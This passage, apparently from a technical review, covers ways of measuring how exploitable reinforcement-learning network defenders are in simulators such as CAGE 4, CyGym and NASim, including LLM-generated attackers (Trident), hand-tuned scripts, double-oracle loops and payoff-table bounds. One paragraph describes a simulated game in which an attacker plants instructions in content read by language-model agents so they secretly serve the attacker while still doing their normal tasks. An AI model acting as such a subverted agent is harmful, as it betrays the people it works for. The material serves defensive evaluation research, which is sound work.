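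The four fresh attackers in the previous section are a more independent check, and they did no more damage to generation 82 than the pool had. McDonald also compared the best co-trained agents with the strongest fresh attacker, a fresh defender trained against the best co-trained attacker, and two agents that act at random. Each pairing played 1,000 games, and the entries are the defender's average loss per game.

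| | Co-trained attacker | Fresh attacker | Random attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Co-trained defender | 4.79 | 5.38 | 0.03 |
| Fresh defender | 4.02 | 4.98 | 0.03 |
| Random defender | 15.43 | 12.24 | 4.06 |

The fresh attacker scored only 0.59 points more per game against the co-trained defender of generation 82 than the co-trained attacker did, or about 12% more. McDonald's training method can find much larger weaknesses when they exist. The first defender had only faced an attacker acting at random, and the attacker trained in the same generation scored 56.20 points per game against it, close to the maximum. The small gain against generation 82 is therefore decent evidence that this defender is hard to exploit, at least in a game of 12 steps.

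The table also shows why a tester shouldn't reuse a fresh attacker on a different defender. McDonald's fresh attacker did less damage to the random defender than the co-trained attacker did, because it had specialised in one opponent and played almost deterministically.

Nguyen (2025), in *Automated Cyber Defense Based on Reinforcement Learning Techniques*, also trained attackers and defenders together, using an extended version of NASim (Network Attack Simulator) with five hosts. The defender can block an IP address or set up a decoy. Nguyen compared two multi-agent forms of PPO. In MAPPO, the critic, which estimates future rewards, uses both sides' information during training, while in IPPO each side's critic uses only that side's information. Nguyen trained both with accurate alerts and again with false alerts about SSH, a remote login service.

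Nguyen's "worst-case" attackers were saved during training, not newly trained against each defender. The training program saved the attacker and the defender every 100,000 steps, and Nguyen played each defender against the saved attackers and kept its worst result. Training with accurate alerts took 400,000 steps, which suggests only about four saved attackers per algorithm. The entries below are the average number of hosts the attacker broke into in the simulator.

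| Attacker and alerts | No defender | MAPPO defender | IPPO defender |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random, accurate alerts | 3.80 | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| Random, some false alerts | 3.80 | 0.72 | 0.68 |
| Worst saved attacker, accurate alerts | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Worst saved attacker, some false alerts | 3 | 3 | 2 |

Nguyen interprets the single compromised host in the third row as robustness against a sophisticated attacker, but trained attackers broke into one host even when there was no defender. Only the IPPO defender with false alerts reduced that count. With no defender, the trained attackers also broke into fewer hosts than an attacker acting at random, so either they were poor attackers or they were trained for something other than a high count. The hosts are worth between 10 and 100 points each, so the number compromised may be a bad measure of the damage.

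Still, Nguyen's attackers found a weakness that a fixed script would have missed. When the simulator produced false alerts, they gradually shifted towards SSH exploits, which the defender had the most trouble telling from ordinary logins.

### How Trident builds an attacker

The most extensive attack on defenders trained against scripts is Trident, in which language models write the attacker as a Python program. It has three modules:

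- The Log Summarizer condenses the record of an earlier attack. It keeps every important step, such as a successful exploit, and a random sample of the failures and routine scans.
- The Planner reads the summary and proposes a strategy in general terms.
- The Coder turns the strategy into Python and gets up to three attempts to produce code that runs.

Only the Planner learns. It is a fairly small model, with 7 billion parameters. For each summary it proposes eight strategies, and a sandbox runs each one against the frozen defender for a whole episode. The training program then compares each strategy's reward *r* with the rewards of the whole group:

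`advantage = (r − group mean) / group standard deviation`

Training makes strategies with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely. The Planner gets one reward for a complete program, so it never has to learn which of 500 actions caused the result.

The attacker is trained on its own reward, which stands in for the defender's loss. In CAGE 4, it receives 0.3 for gaining root access, 0.2 for a successful *Impact*, and smaller amounts for user access and scans, with a bonus for speed and penalties for failed exploits and invalid actions. Masukawa and colleagues found that this reward had a strong negative correlation with the defender's score in CAGE 4, between −0.87 and −0.94. In CyberWheel, the other simulator they used, the attacker initially had no penalty for attacking decoys. It learned to hit them repeatedly, which raised both its own reward and the defender's score.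 Adding a penalty for touching decoys fixed this.

Trident's CAGE 4 attacker is a modified version of the standard script, FiniteStateRedAgent. The generated code can change the probabilities of the script's actions, which hosts it favours, and how it processes new observations, while the script handles everything else. This makes the search much easier because every candidate starts out as a working attacker. It also rules out any strategy that doesn't fit the script's structure, so the worst possible attacker could do more damage than any Trident finds.

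### Trident's results

Masukawa and colleagues trained a separate Planner against each of five frozen defenders. Four of them play CAGE 4. GNN is a retrained copy of KEEP, which represents the computer network as a graph. HMARL3 and HMARL4 are versions of H-MARL, a hierarchical defender whose master policy assigns tasks such as investigation and recovery to more specialised policies. MARL gives each of its five defending agents its own neural network, which learns only from what that agent observes. The fifth defender plays CyberWheel on a network of 15 hosts and earns points when the attacker falls for its decoys.

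The comparison attackers include the simulators' own scripts, an untrained copy of the 7-billion-parameter Planner, and a PPO attacker trained from scratch against each defender. Each entry is the defender's average score, so a lower number means a more damaging attack.

| Frozen defender | Standard script | Untrained Planner | PPO attacker | Trident |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GNN | −202.34 | −498.74 | −311.11 | −2,083.68 |
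| HMARL3 | −132.63 | −598.09 | −271.88 | −849.85 |
| HMARL4 | −940.87 | −1,701.01 | −314.52 | −2,241.72 |
| MARL | −171.09 | −435.84 | −262.13 | −1,716.73 |
| CyberWheel defender | 4,574.59 | 2,107.84 | −66.35 | 35.70 |

All four CAGE 4 defenders did far worse against Trident than against the scripted attacker they were built to stop. Masukawa and colleagues report an average degradation of 628% for Trident and 36% for the PPO attacker. Using GPT-4o as the Planner, without further training, gave 49%.

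The untrained Planner outperformed the PPO attacker against every CAGE 4 defender. The comparison slightly favors the untrained Planner because its averages exclude programs that crashed, while Trident's include them. The result still suggests that a good part of Trident's strength comes from starting with a working script, though training then added a great deal more.

### Weak attackers make defenders look safe

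The PPO attacker clearly failed as a best-response oracle against HMARL4. This defender loses 940.87 points to the standard script, so it must lose at least that many to a true best response. It lost only 314.52 to the PPO attacker, which therefore fell short of the best response by at least 626 points, and by at least 1,927 if Trident's attack is the benchmark. A tester with only the PPO attacker would have found that it did less damage than the script, a result much like the negative exploitability on Miles's poster.

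The other three PPO results are more likely to mislead because nothing about them looks wrong. In each case the PPO attacker did somewhat more damage than the script, which a tester could easily take as a sign that the defender has only minor weaknesses. Yet the PPO attacker took between 262 and 315 points from each of the four defenders, even though their losses to Trident ranged from 850 to 2,242. The PPO results probably reflect the attacker's limits more than the defenders' quality. They also rank the defenders misleadingly, since MARL lost the least to the PPO attacker but lost twice as much to Trident as HMARL3 did.

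The PPO attackers don't seem to have failed from too little training. Each trained for 4 million simulator steps, compared with 1.2 million for Trident. But each had to choose among all combinations of action and host, and an invalid choice wasted a turn.

In CyberWheel, the same kind of PPO attacker did slightly better than Trident, lowering the defender's score to −66.35, compared with 35.70 for Trident. An oracle that works well in one simulator can therefore fail badly in another, so a tester has to check it on the network where it will be used.

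In *A Red Teaming Framework for Evaluating Robustness*, Shaikh, Bastian and Shah (2026) report an even more extreme failure. They attacked H-MARL Expert, whose master policy follows fixed expert rules, and counted the episodes in which the attacker broke into at least one host through its own exploits. An attacker trained with PPO alone succeeded in 0 of 200 episodes because it had collapsed into scanning for new machines at nearly every step. The attacker succeeded in all 200 when a frozen language model suggested a goal and a target every 20 steps and PPO learned to choose the actions.

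Shaikh and colleagues designed the reward for the combined attacker, not for PPO alone, so the zero isn't the best that PPO could do. A hurried tester might still have published it as evidence that the defender was impenetrable. The 200 successes are also weaker evidence than they look, because breaking into one host is easy. Rice and colleagues report that even the standard script typically has a foothold on about 19% of the hosts that KEEP defends.

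Averaging over training runs can hide a weakness too. Masukawa and colleagues tried a version of Trident that gave the Coder only one attempt, and its three runs against HMARL3 scored −646, −1,358 and −741. They regard the −1,358 run as an outlier and prefer the full version, whose three runs all ended near −850, which is sensible if the goal is a reliable training method. But the outlier is the most important result for measuring exploitability, because it means the defender's worst case is probably at least 500 points worse than the headline figure. An evaluator should save that attacker and run it on new episodes.

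### Why the percentages mislead

Masukawa and colleagues calculate degradation relative to the score against the script:

`degradation = (score against script − score against new attacker) / |score against script|`

A perfect CAGE 4 score is close to zero, and percentage degradation is measured relative to the defender's score against the script. If a defender does well against the script, a small additional loss therefore becomes a large percentage. For example, a defender whose score fell from −1 to −11 would show a degradation of 1,000% after losing 10 points. Trident took 717 more points from HMARL3 than the script did, a degradation of 541%. It took 1,301 more points from HMARL4, but the degradation was only 138% because HMARL4 was already doing badly against the script.

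Averaging these percentages can reverse the conclusion. The four defenders lost an average of 290 points to the PPO attacker and 362 to the script, so the PPO attacker was weaker in points. Its 36% average makes it look somewhat stronger because HMARL4 has by far the largest denominator, so the large improvement on HMARL4 has little effect on the percentage average.

Percentage changes in score aren't comparable between CyberWheel and CAGE 4. The CyberWheel defender starts with a positive score, so losing 99% means it lost almost everything it had earned. In CAGE 4 the score starts out negative and can fall much further. Differences in points avoid the problem of dividing by the starting score, as long as the scores come from the same simulator and scoring rule.

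### An attacker set by hand

Trident's attacks required three large GPUs, but a person can do similar damage by editing the standard attack script. Rice and colleagues made an attacker called Wrecker by choosing new settings for that script, FiniteStateRedAgent, by hand, without search, training or a language model. Wrecker has the same actions as the standard script, but it is more likely to exploit a host once it has scanned it (a probability of 0.8 instead of 0.5) and to escalate to root once it has user access (0.9 instead of 0.5). With root access, it spends nearly all its time on *Impact* and on degrading services, the two actions that most directly hurt the defender's score. It also tends to return to hosts where it already has root.

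KEEP's score fell from −187.32 against the standard script to −1,115.65 against Wrecker, the drop mentioned earlier. H-MARL Expert's score fell from −136.43 to −842.76. Both defenders lost about six times as much to Wrecker as to the script. Trident's result against HMARL3, which is the same released policy as H-MARL Expert, was almost identical at −849.85.

Rice and colleagues also ran milder versions of the attack against KEEP, and the results show where the damage comes from. The middle column is the share of the attacker's next-host choices that go to hosts where it already has root.

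| Attacker | Priority for hosts with root | KEEP's score |
|---|---|---|
| Standard script | None | −187 |
| Wrecker's action probabilities only | None | −317 |
| Milder Wrecker | 4% | −325 |
| Milder Wrecker | 16% | −539 |
| Milder Wrecker | 32% | −773 |
| Milder Wrecker | 48% | −928 |
| Wrecker | 64% | −1,116 |

The faster route to root accounts for only about 14% of the extra loss. The rest appears when the attacker goes back to the machines it controls and keeps disrupting them, which any human attacker would think to do but the standard script does only by chance.

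A drop of this size proves that the score against the standard script badly understates the worst case. The defenders' exploitability may still be smaller than the drop, because even the best possible defender might lose heavily to Wrecker. Rice and colleagues have some evidence that much of the loss is avoidable. They added a simple rule that uses the true state of the network to restore compromised hosts when the responsible agent is free. The rule recovered about 67% of the extra loss for KEEP and 59% for H-MARL. These figures are optimistic because a real defender can't see the true state.

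### An attacker that distracts the defender

Wrecker wins by being more aggressive. Meijer (2024), in the University of Edinburgh master's thesis *The Art of Digital Deception*, looked for an attacker that could manipulate the defender. Meijer first trained a defender on the CAGE 2 network against the challenge's two scripted attackers, B-line and Meander. Its score was middling by the standards of the original competition, close to that of the 12th-ranked submission. Meijer then froze the defender and trained a PPO attacker that could act and observe but had no access to the defender's weights.

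At first, the attacker couldn't learn much against a competent defender because almost everything it tried failed. Meijer therefore trained it for 600,000 steps against a defender that only watched, until it could reliably complete an intrusion, and then for another 2 million steps against the competent one. Under several versions of the reward, the attacker settled into repeatedly breaking into one host while the defender kept restoring it. This lowered the defender's score, but the attacker never reached the operational server, so Meijer added large rewards for progress towards it.

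Meijer tested the result over 1,000 episodes of 100 steps:

| Attacker | Defender's score | Episodes with root on the operational server | Episodes without a successful *Impact* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meander | −27.5 | 0.0% | 100.0% |
| B-line | −23.4 | 0.5% | 99.7% |
| Trained attacker | −119.3 | 99.7% | 59.4% |

The defender was almost perfect against both scripted attackers, but the trained attacker gained root on the most important server in nearly every episode. In many of those episodes, only a last-minute *Restore* prevented an *Impact*. When Meijer extended the episodes to 150 steps, the share of episodes without an *Impact* fell to 49.4%, so some of the defender's apparent success came from episodes ending before the attacker could carry one out.

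The attacker worked partly by exploiting the defender's habits. The defender usually responded to an escalation on a user machine by restoring that machine or placing a decoy on an enterprise host. To keep an enterprise host it already held, the attacker would escalate again on a user machine it had taken earlier. The defender then used its turn in the wrong subnet, and the attacker gained a step. The scripted attackers never move backwards like this, so the defender had no chance to learn that such a move could be a distraction.

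Meijer's experiment shows that an attacker can steer a defender using only ordinary moves in the game. It covers only one home-made defender, and the best CAGE 2 entries might have done better or worse. About 7% of the attacker's actions were invalid, so a better-trained attacker might have done more damage.

One response is to train the defender against the new attacker. Meijer cites earlier work by Gleave and colleagues, who found that this makes an agent more robust to that attack, but that a tester can repeat the process and find another attack.

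### The precedent in Go

The best-known example of this cycle comes from Go, where the programs are far stronger than any network defender. They learn through self-play, a form of co-training in which a program plays against copies of itself. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2023) froze KataGo, a leading open-source Go program, and trained an attacker against it. The attacker won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings, although human amateurs could easily beat the attacker.

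Unlike the exploit that Timbers and colleagues found in their own Go program, the main attack on KataGo doesn't depend on a quirk of computer scoring. The attacker lures KataGo into forming a large ring of stones and then surrounds the ring. KataGo doesn't detect the danger until it is too late to save the stones. Human experts learned the technique and used it to beat strong Go programs without a computer's help. Versions of KataGo trained against the attack still had the underlying weakness.

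The follow-up paper, *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024), tested three defences: training the program on hand-made examples of the dangerous positions, repeatedly training it against new attackers, and replacing the network's architecture. Some stopped known attacks, but none withstood a newly trained attacker. Most of the reliable new attacks were variations on the same ring.

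## Estimating the Nash gap for a pool of attackers and defenders

The Go researchers found an attack, and after the program was retrained against it, they found another. Double oracle automates this cycle for both sides of a game and estimates the Nash gap as it runs. It keeps one pool of trained attackers and one of trained defenders, and in each round it trains a new policy for each side to beat the other side's current mixture of policies. Policy-space response oracles (PSRO) is the general form of this method, and it usually uses reinforcement learning to train the new policies.

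Two papers had already applied the method to cyber defence in 2019. *Adversarial Deep Reinforcement Learning based Adaptive Moving Target Defense* applied it to defenders that keep changing a system's configuration, and *Finding Needles in a Moving Haystack* applied it to choosing which security alerts to investigate first.

### How the loop works

Each round has four steps:

1. **Fill in the payoff table.** The simulator plays every defender in the pool against every attacker for a number of episodes. The average loss goes into the cell for that pair.
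2. **Solve the table.** A standard solver finds a Nash equilibrium of the restricted game, in which each side can only play policies from its pool. The solution gives each policy a probability.
3. **Train a response for each side.** One training run looks for the attacker that does the most damage to the defender's mixture. Another looks for the defender that loses least to the attacker's mixture.
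4. **Stop or continue.** If neither new policy beats its own side's current mixture, the loop ends. Otherwise the new policies join the pools and the next round begins.

The last step gives the estimated gap:

`measured gap = L(defender mixture, new attacker) − L(new defender, attacker mixture)`

This is the Nash gap from the first section, with trained policies in place of exact best responses. It takes little extra computation, because the next payoff table already requires the new policies' results against the old ones. The loss between a new policy and a mixture is the average of those results, weighted by the mixture's probabilities.

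Suppose the loop starts the small game with only D1 and A1 and has perfect oracles.

| Round | Defender plays | Attacker plays | Loss now | Loss to new attacker | New defender's loss | Measured gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | D1 | A1 | 2 | 8 (A2) | 2 (D1 again) | 6 |
| 2 | D1 | A2 | 8 | 8 (A2 again) | 2 (D2) | 6 |
| 3 | D1 and D2 evenly | A1 and A2 evenly | 5 | 5 | 5 | 0 |

The gap doesn't shrink in the second round, although the attacker pool has grown. In larger games, the defender's exploitability can even rise from one round to the next, because each equilibrium only protects against the attackers already in the table. The latest mixture may therefore not be the best, and a tester has to measure the one the owner will deploy.

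The proof that double oracle reaches an equilibrium assumes exact best responses and enough rounds, but in practice training yields only approximate best responses and the budget is limited. The experiments in *A Scalable Approach to Solving Simulation-Based Network Security Games* run for at most 15 rounds, even if the responses are still improving.

The gap also depends on which measure fills the table. *PoolFlip* (2025) studies a game of stealthy takeovers and uses measures designed for that game, including a win rate based on who owns the resources. If the table holds win rates, a gap of zero means that neither side can win more often by switching to another strategy in the table. An attacker could still win equally often but do far more damage.

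### Three numbers called exploitability

Suppose the small game has a third attacker, A3, whose attack is a long sequence of moves that the loop's training runs never find.

| | Attacker A1 | Attacker A2 | Attacker A3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defender D1 | 2 | 8 | 9 |
| Defender D2 | 8 | 2 | 3 |

The even defender mixture loses 6 on average to A3, which is 1 more than the loop's apparent worst case of 5. Whether a tester notices depends on which of three numbers they calculate:

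- **The pool gap** only lets each side switch to policies already in the table. It is 0 here, as it is for any exact equilibrium of any table. It can reveal a mistake in solving or filling in the table, but it can't reveal an attack that isn't there.
- **The loop gap** lets each side switch to the responses from the loop's latest training runs. It is also 0 here, because those runs missed A3.
- **The fresh-attacker gain** comes from freezing the defender's mixture and training an independent attacker against it. It is 1 if that attacker finds A3.

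Papers may call any of these gaps "exploitability". The pool gap can be near zero even when the defender is very poor. For example, it is exactly zero for a pool with only one weak attacker and one weak defender. The loop gap is much more informative, but its oracles may miss the same strategies that the runs that built the pool missed.

Even an accurate fresh-attacker gain can differ slightly from the defender's exploitability, because adding A3 also changes the best result that any defender could guarantee. A defender that plays D1 with probability *p* loses 8 − 6*p* to A1 and 3 + 6*p* to A3. A2 no longer matters, because A3 does 1 point more damage than A2 to both defenders. The losses to A1 and A3 both equal 5.5 at *p* = 5/12. The even mixture loses 6 to A3, so its exploitability is 6 − 5.5 = 0.5. The owner can recover this half point of the gain by changing how often the system plays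 D1 and D2, but avoiding the other half point would take a new defender.

A missing defender can matter just as much. Suppose someone could train D3, which loses 4 to every attacker. The best guaranteed loss falls to 4, and the even mixture's exploitability rises to 2, although its worst loss is still 6. Training a fresh attacker wouldn't reveal this change, but training a fresh defender against the attacker's even mixture would, because that defender would lose 4 instead of 5. The full gap is then 6 − 4 = 2, which here equals the exploitability. An owner who only wants to know how much they could lose can skip training a fresh defender, but that step is essential for judging how close a defender is to the best possible one.

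Experiments on games with known answers show that a gap can remain even when the table is complete. Lanier and colleagues used synthetic games with 21 policies per side and let the pools grow from 3 to 14 policies per side over 12 rounds. They tested each final mixture against all 21 policies and measured the gap as the larger of the two sides' gains, divided by the payoff range. When the loop simulated every cell in its table, the average gap was still 0.036 in one game and 0.045 in Colonel Blotto, a game about dividing soldiers between battlefields. Noise explains some of the gap, because each cell used only four episodes, but the mixtures also faced policies that had never entered their pools.

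McDonald's experiment with five machines is unusual in reporting both a pool measure and results from fresh attackers. The two agreed closely, but a tester can confirm such agreement only by running the test with fresh attackers as well.

### Why a level payoff is not a small gap

*A Scalable Approach to Solving Simulation-Based Network Security Games* introduces MetaDOAR, a version of double oracle for very large networks in the CyGym simulator. To show that the double oracle loop converges, the paper plots the average of the attacker's and defender's payoffs at each round's equilibrium on a network of 1,000 devices. This average improves quickly in the first three rounds and then levels off at about 0.1 per device.

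A level payoff shows only that the new policies have stopped changing the average result. In the small game, the payoff would stay at 5 as long as the training runs missed A3, just as it would if A3 didn't exist.

The paper's comparison between methods doesn't measure exploitability either. On 1,000 devices, the average payoff per device at equilibrium is 0.140 for MetaDOAR and 0.070 for DOAR, which MetaDOAR extends. This payoff is averaged over players, so either a stronger attacker or a stronger defender could raise it. The paper describes the game as zero-sum, but then the average of both sides' payoffs would always be zero, so the experiments seem to have used separate rewards for each side. Playing each method's defenders against the other's attackers would have been a better test, but it still wouldn't replace testing the defenders against new attackers.

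The paper does offer a useful piece of theory about how far its oracle might fall short. Instead of considering every device at each step, MetaDOAR ranks them with a small neural network and acts only on those at the top. With the published settings, it considers just 3 devices out of 1,000, or 4 out of 10,000. Let Δ be the most that this shortlist ever costs in a single decision, measured in long-run payoff. A policy that always takes the best action on the shortlist then falls short of the true best response by at most

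`Δ + γΔ + γ²Δ + … = Δ / (1 − γ)`

where γ is the discount factor.

A bound like this could connect the loop gap to the exact gap. If each oracle falls short by at most ε, and neither finds an improvement, then neither side can gain more than ε. The exact Nash gap is then at most 2ε, and in a zero-sum game the defender's exploitability is also at most 2ε.

In practice, the bound gives no such guarantee for MetaDOAR because nobody has measured Δ. The experiments use γ = 0.99, which multiplies Δ by 100, so a shortlist that loses up to 0.05 points per decision could leave the oracle 5 points short. The proof also assumes that the policy always picks the best action on the shortlist, but a trained network may not. If the most damaging attack begins on a device that the ranking leaves off the shortlist, the loop can level off without trying that attack.

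### Errors in the payoff table

Each cell in the payoff table is an average over simulated episodes, so it contains some error. Reducing that error takes many episodes because the number of cells grows with the square of the pool size. With 14 attackers and 14 defenders, the table has 196 cells, and running only four episodes per cell takes 784 episodes. Solving the table takes milliseconds.

An error in the table can lead the solver to choose the wrong mixture. How much this matters is easiest to work out in a zero-sum game. Let τ be the largest error in any cell, *v* the value of the true table, and *v̂* the value of the estimated one. The solver picks a defender mixture whose estimated worst loss is *v̂*. Its true worst loss against the attackers in the pool can be at most τ higher. And since no cell is off by more than τ, *v̂* can't exceed *v* by more than τ. Therefore

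`true worst loss within the pool ≤ v̂ + τ ≤ v + 2τ`

The defender's exploitability within the pool is thus at most 2τ. Tuyls and colleagues proved more generally that an equilibrium of the estimated table is a 2τ-equilibrium of the true one, a result Lanier and colleagues build on. Neither side can then gain more than 2τ by switching, whether or not the game is zero-sum. If a paper adds up both sides' gains, its Nash gap could be as large as 4τ.

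One badly estimated cell can make this bound useless. For example, if we add a defender that loses 10 points to every attacker to the game with A1, A2 and A3, the equilibrium uses neither that defender nor A2. If the estimate for the cell where these two meet is off by 3 points and every other estimate is accurate to within 0.1, the bound allows either side to gain up to 6 points. Yet the error doesn't affect how much either side can gain, because both sides would have to change their policies to reach that cell.

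Lanier and colleagues prove a sharper bound that ignores such cells. Let *q*₁, *q*₂ and so on be the probabilities of the attackers in the equilibrium mixture, and let *e*(*i*, *j*) be the size of the error in the cell for defender *i* and attacker *j*. If the solver is exact, then

`defender's possible gain ≤ 2 × max over i of [ q₁·e(i, 1) + q₂·e(i, 2) + … ]`

A matching bound on the attacker's gain uses the defender's probabilities. These averages cannot exceed τ, so the new bound is at least as tight as the old one. In the example, the new bound is 0.2, compared with 6 for the old one.

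The formula also shows which cells a tester needs to simulate: every attacker against each defender in the mixture, and every defender against each attacker in the mixture. An attacker with zero probability still matters if it meets a defender that the owner will deploy, because a real attacker could switch to it. With *n* policies on each side and *s* of them in each equilibrium mixture, the number of necessary cells is

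`2ns − s²`

With 21 policies per side and 2 in each mixture, 80 of the 441 cells matter. In the Colonel Blotto game, each mixture contained 12 policies, so 360 cells mattered and the potential saving was much smaller.

Lanier and colleagues use this to run fewer simulations. Their method trains a model on the cells measured so far, uses it to predict the rest, and then mostly simulates cells that strongly influence the equilibrium and whose predictions are uncertain. It also picks a few cells at random, in case a prediction is wrong despite having low uncertainty. Over the 12 rounds of the synthetic experiments, the method used 256 episodes, compared with 784 for simulating every cell. In the first game, it reached an average gap of 0.024, compared with 0.036 for the full table, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. In Blotto, the full table was clearly better, with a gap of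 0.045 compared with 0.082 for the method.

They also tested the bounds in 240 runs with known payoffs. Every bound held in every run, after allowing for solver error. The tightest bound was typically 2.3 times the true gap, compared with 11.4 times for the 2τ bound. But computing these bounds requires knowing the size of the errors, which can't be found without the true payoff table, and a tester working on a real simulator doesn't have that table.

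### A certificate for the table

Lanier and colleagues therefore provide a separate certificate that needs only the simulated results. To bound the attacker's gain, the tester fills each missing cell with the highest payoff the attacker could get, then calculates how much the attacker would gain by switching. The tester does the same for the defender, takes the larger gain, and adds an allowance for noise and solver error. For the certificate to apply, the tester must have simulated every attacker policy in the attacker's equilibrium mixture against every defender policy in the defender's.

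Suppose the pool contains A3, but nobody has simulated it against D2, and the prediction model wrongly predicts a loss of 0 for that pairing. A3 then seems to inflict only (9 + 0)/2 = 4.5 points on the even mixture, so the solver keeps that mixture and reports a loss of 5. If no loss can exceed 10, the certificate replaces the prediction with 10. A3 could then inflict as much as (9 + 10)/2 = 9.5 points, a gain of 4.5 over the reported loss. The true gain is only 1, but the large possible gain gives the tester a reason to simulate A3 against D2, which reveals that A3 inflicts more than the reported loss.

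The certificate can be computed from any number of episodes, but with few episodes per cell it rules out very little because the allowance for noise is large. The synthetic experiments used tables of 441 cells, four episodes per cell and noise equal to 0.1 of the payoff range. At 95% confidence, the formula gives an allowance of about 0.48, almost half the range, before counting any actual gap. Reducing the allowance to 0.02 would take about 2,600 episodes per cell.

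More importantly, it only covers policies that are already in the pool. If the loop never discovers A3, the table has no column for it, and the even mixture's certificate would be 0 plus the allowance, however much damage A3 could do. Lanier and colleagues' conclusion that an analyst can state how exploitable a defence is "without ever simulating the full game" is true of the payoff table but not of everything an attacker could do in the simulator.

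The same limit applies to their results on two cybersecurity simulators. In the first, CyGym, an attacker spreads through a partly hidden network. The second extends CyGym to a network of language-model agents. The attacker plants instructions in content that an agent reads, which can make the agent work for the attacker while still completing its normal task. The defender can audit, re-prompt, reset or isolate agents, but gets only noisy signals about which ones the attacker has subverted.

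Both experiments tested how few cells each method had to simulate to complete a small table. CyGym had six policies per side, with 11 of the 36 cells missing. The language-model game had seven per side, with 13 of 49 missing. In both games, the new method needed to simulate only one missing cell to reach the lowest gap that any method achieved. Choosing cells at random worked about as well in CyGym, as long as the model still predicted the rest. In the language-model game, random choice needed four cells to reach the same gap.

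These are good results for estimating payoffs. But each experiment measured a pool gap, using a reference table of the same six or seven policies per side. This gap shows how close the method came to the equilibrium of that table. The experiments did not test the resulting defender against new attackers, so they don't show whether it was hard to exploit. *CyGym* itself reports that equilibrium strategies tended to beat simple hand-written baselines in a case study of Volt Typhoon, a state-sponsored hacking campaign, but they could do so even if the gap were large.

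### Using several oracles

A better oracle makes the loop gap more informative. In standard double oracle, one learning method trains all the responses for a side. Palmer and colleagues extend this to several response oracles, so different methods can train responses to the same mixture and their policies can compete in the same payoff table.

The tester can then take the most damaging response, as with fresh attackers. Palmer and colleagues also propose using the extension to evaluate the growing number of open-source defenders together. Comparing defenders in a common table is much fairer than comparing scores that each developer obtained against a different attacker. But a defender's share of the equilibrium mixture does not measure its quality, because two nearly identical defenders could split one share, and a defender with no share might become essential once a new attacker joins the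 pool.

The results on Miles's poster come from a framework built on this approach. The exploitability the poster reports is the attacker's half of the loop gap. The second experiment used another network simulator, PrimAITE, and the attacker's oracle was a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly selects and varies the best candidates from a population. The measured gain fell by 81%, from 0.01938 to 0.0036.

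The gain of 0.0036 is easier to interpret than the −12.50 on CAGE 2, because a positive gain means the oracle still found a better attack. But whether 0.0036 is negligible or important depends on the range of payoffs in the game.

### When the best response is easy to compute

The oracle's shortfall almost disappears if the game is simple enough. In Hammar and Stadler's intrusion-response game, each side has only two choices at each step, "stop" and "continue". The attacker's first stop begins the intrusion and the second ends it. Each stop by the defender triggers the next of its seven defensive measures, in order of increasing cost.

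The scoring makes timing difficult for the defender. The defender receives a penalty for every step of an intrusion and for using a measure when there is no intrusion, and a reward for using one during an intrusion. Both the reward and the penalty for using a measure are divided by the number of measures left, so the last measure counts seven times as much as the first.

The defender can't see whether an intrusion is under way, but it can summarise everything it has observed in a single number, the probability of an intrusion. It updates this probability using Bayes' rule after each batch of alerts. Its decision depends only on this probability and on how many measures it has left. The attacker sees the true state as well as everything the defender sees, so it can calculate the same probability.

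If one side's strategy is fixed, the other side therefore faces a small decision problem. Dynamic programming can solve it by dividing the probability into a fine grid and calculating the value of each option at every point:

`value of an option = reward now + γ × expected value of the next situation`

The program repeats the calculation until the values settle, then picks the best option at each point. This covers every timing strategy, up to the resolution of the grid, whereas training a neural network might never find the best one.

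Hammar and Stadler also prove that the best strategies use thresholds. The defender should use its next measure once the probability of an intrusion is high enough, with a separate threshold for each number of measures left. Seven thresholds therefore specify a best response for the defender. Their training algorithm, Threshold Fictitious Self-Play (T-FP), searches for thresholds directly and outperformed a state-of-the-art general method on this problem. Their estimated gap fell to small values, which is much stronger evidence of a near-equilibrium in a game this simple than it would be in CAGE 2 or CyGym.

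When testing such a defender against a new attacker, the tester has to freeze both the defender's thresholds and the assumption about the attacker's behavior in its update rule. The rule needs this assumption because the chance that an intrusion has just begun depends on the attacker's strategy. If the test software recalculates the probability using the new attacker's strategy, the defender gets information it wouldn't have in a real attack, and the measured gap may be too small.

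## Testing against attackers kept out of training

Fresh attackers and growing pools both rely on a training run to find the worst attack. A held-out test needs no such search. The tester collects attackers that the defender never met in training, runs each one against the frozen defender, and usually reports the average loss:

`held-out mean = [ L(d, h₁) + L(d, h₂) + … + L(d, hₙ) ] / n`

The tester chose the attackers *h*₁ to *h*ₙ, so this number depends on that choice as much as on the defender. As with fresh attackers, the results only give a lower bound on the defender's worst-case loss:

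`held-out mean ≤ worst held-out loss ≤ max over a of L(d, a)`

A low mean loss against held-out attackers does not guarantee a low worst-case loss. Even the highest loss to a held-out attacker is often a looser bound on the worst case than the loss to a new attacker trained against this defender. The held-out attacker hasn't adapted to the defender and follows its own plan even when that plan fails.

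The test is still worth running because it can include the attackers an owner expects, whereas a best response may depend on a quirk that no real intruder would discover. Once the attackers exist, the test requires only some simulated episodes, and other teams can repeat it with the same opponents. It can also expose a failure that a weak oracle misses. For example, the standard CAGE 4 script did more damage to HMARL4 than the newly trained PPO attacker did.

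### Why the mean is not enough

Suppose a tester runs two defenders against four held-out attackers and records these losses:

| | H1 | H2 | H3 | H4 | Mean | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defender E | 4 | 5 | 5 | 6 | 5 | 6 |
| Defender F | 1 | 1 | 1 | 17 | 5 | 17 |

The means are equal, but an intruder who knows about H4 can do almost three times as much damage against F as against E. The mean would be the right figure if the owner expected to meet the four attackers equally often and intruders didn't switch to whatever works.

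The mean also changes if the tester adds a near-copy of an attacker. With a second copy of H1 in the set, E's mean falls to 4.8 and F's to 4.2, so F now looks better although neither defender has changed. The worst losses are still 6 for E and 17 for F. A tester should report the worst attacker beside the mean, and publish the whole table so readers can apply their own weights.

### Choosing what to hold out

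The easiest split is by random seed. The test attackers share the training attackers' algorithm, goal and settings, and differ only in the random numbers used during training. This split tests whether the defender has memorised individual opponents, but all the attackers may miss the same weaknesses. Copies saved at different points in one training run are even more alike, so they should all go on the same side of the split.

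Holding out a training algorithm usually changes more, because different algorithms can settle on different strategies. The strictest option is to hold out a whole family of behaviour, such as every attacker that returns to machines it already controls. Both Wrecker and Meijer's trained attacker did much of their damage by returning to machines they controlled.

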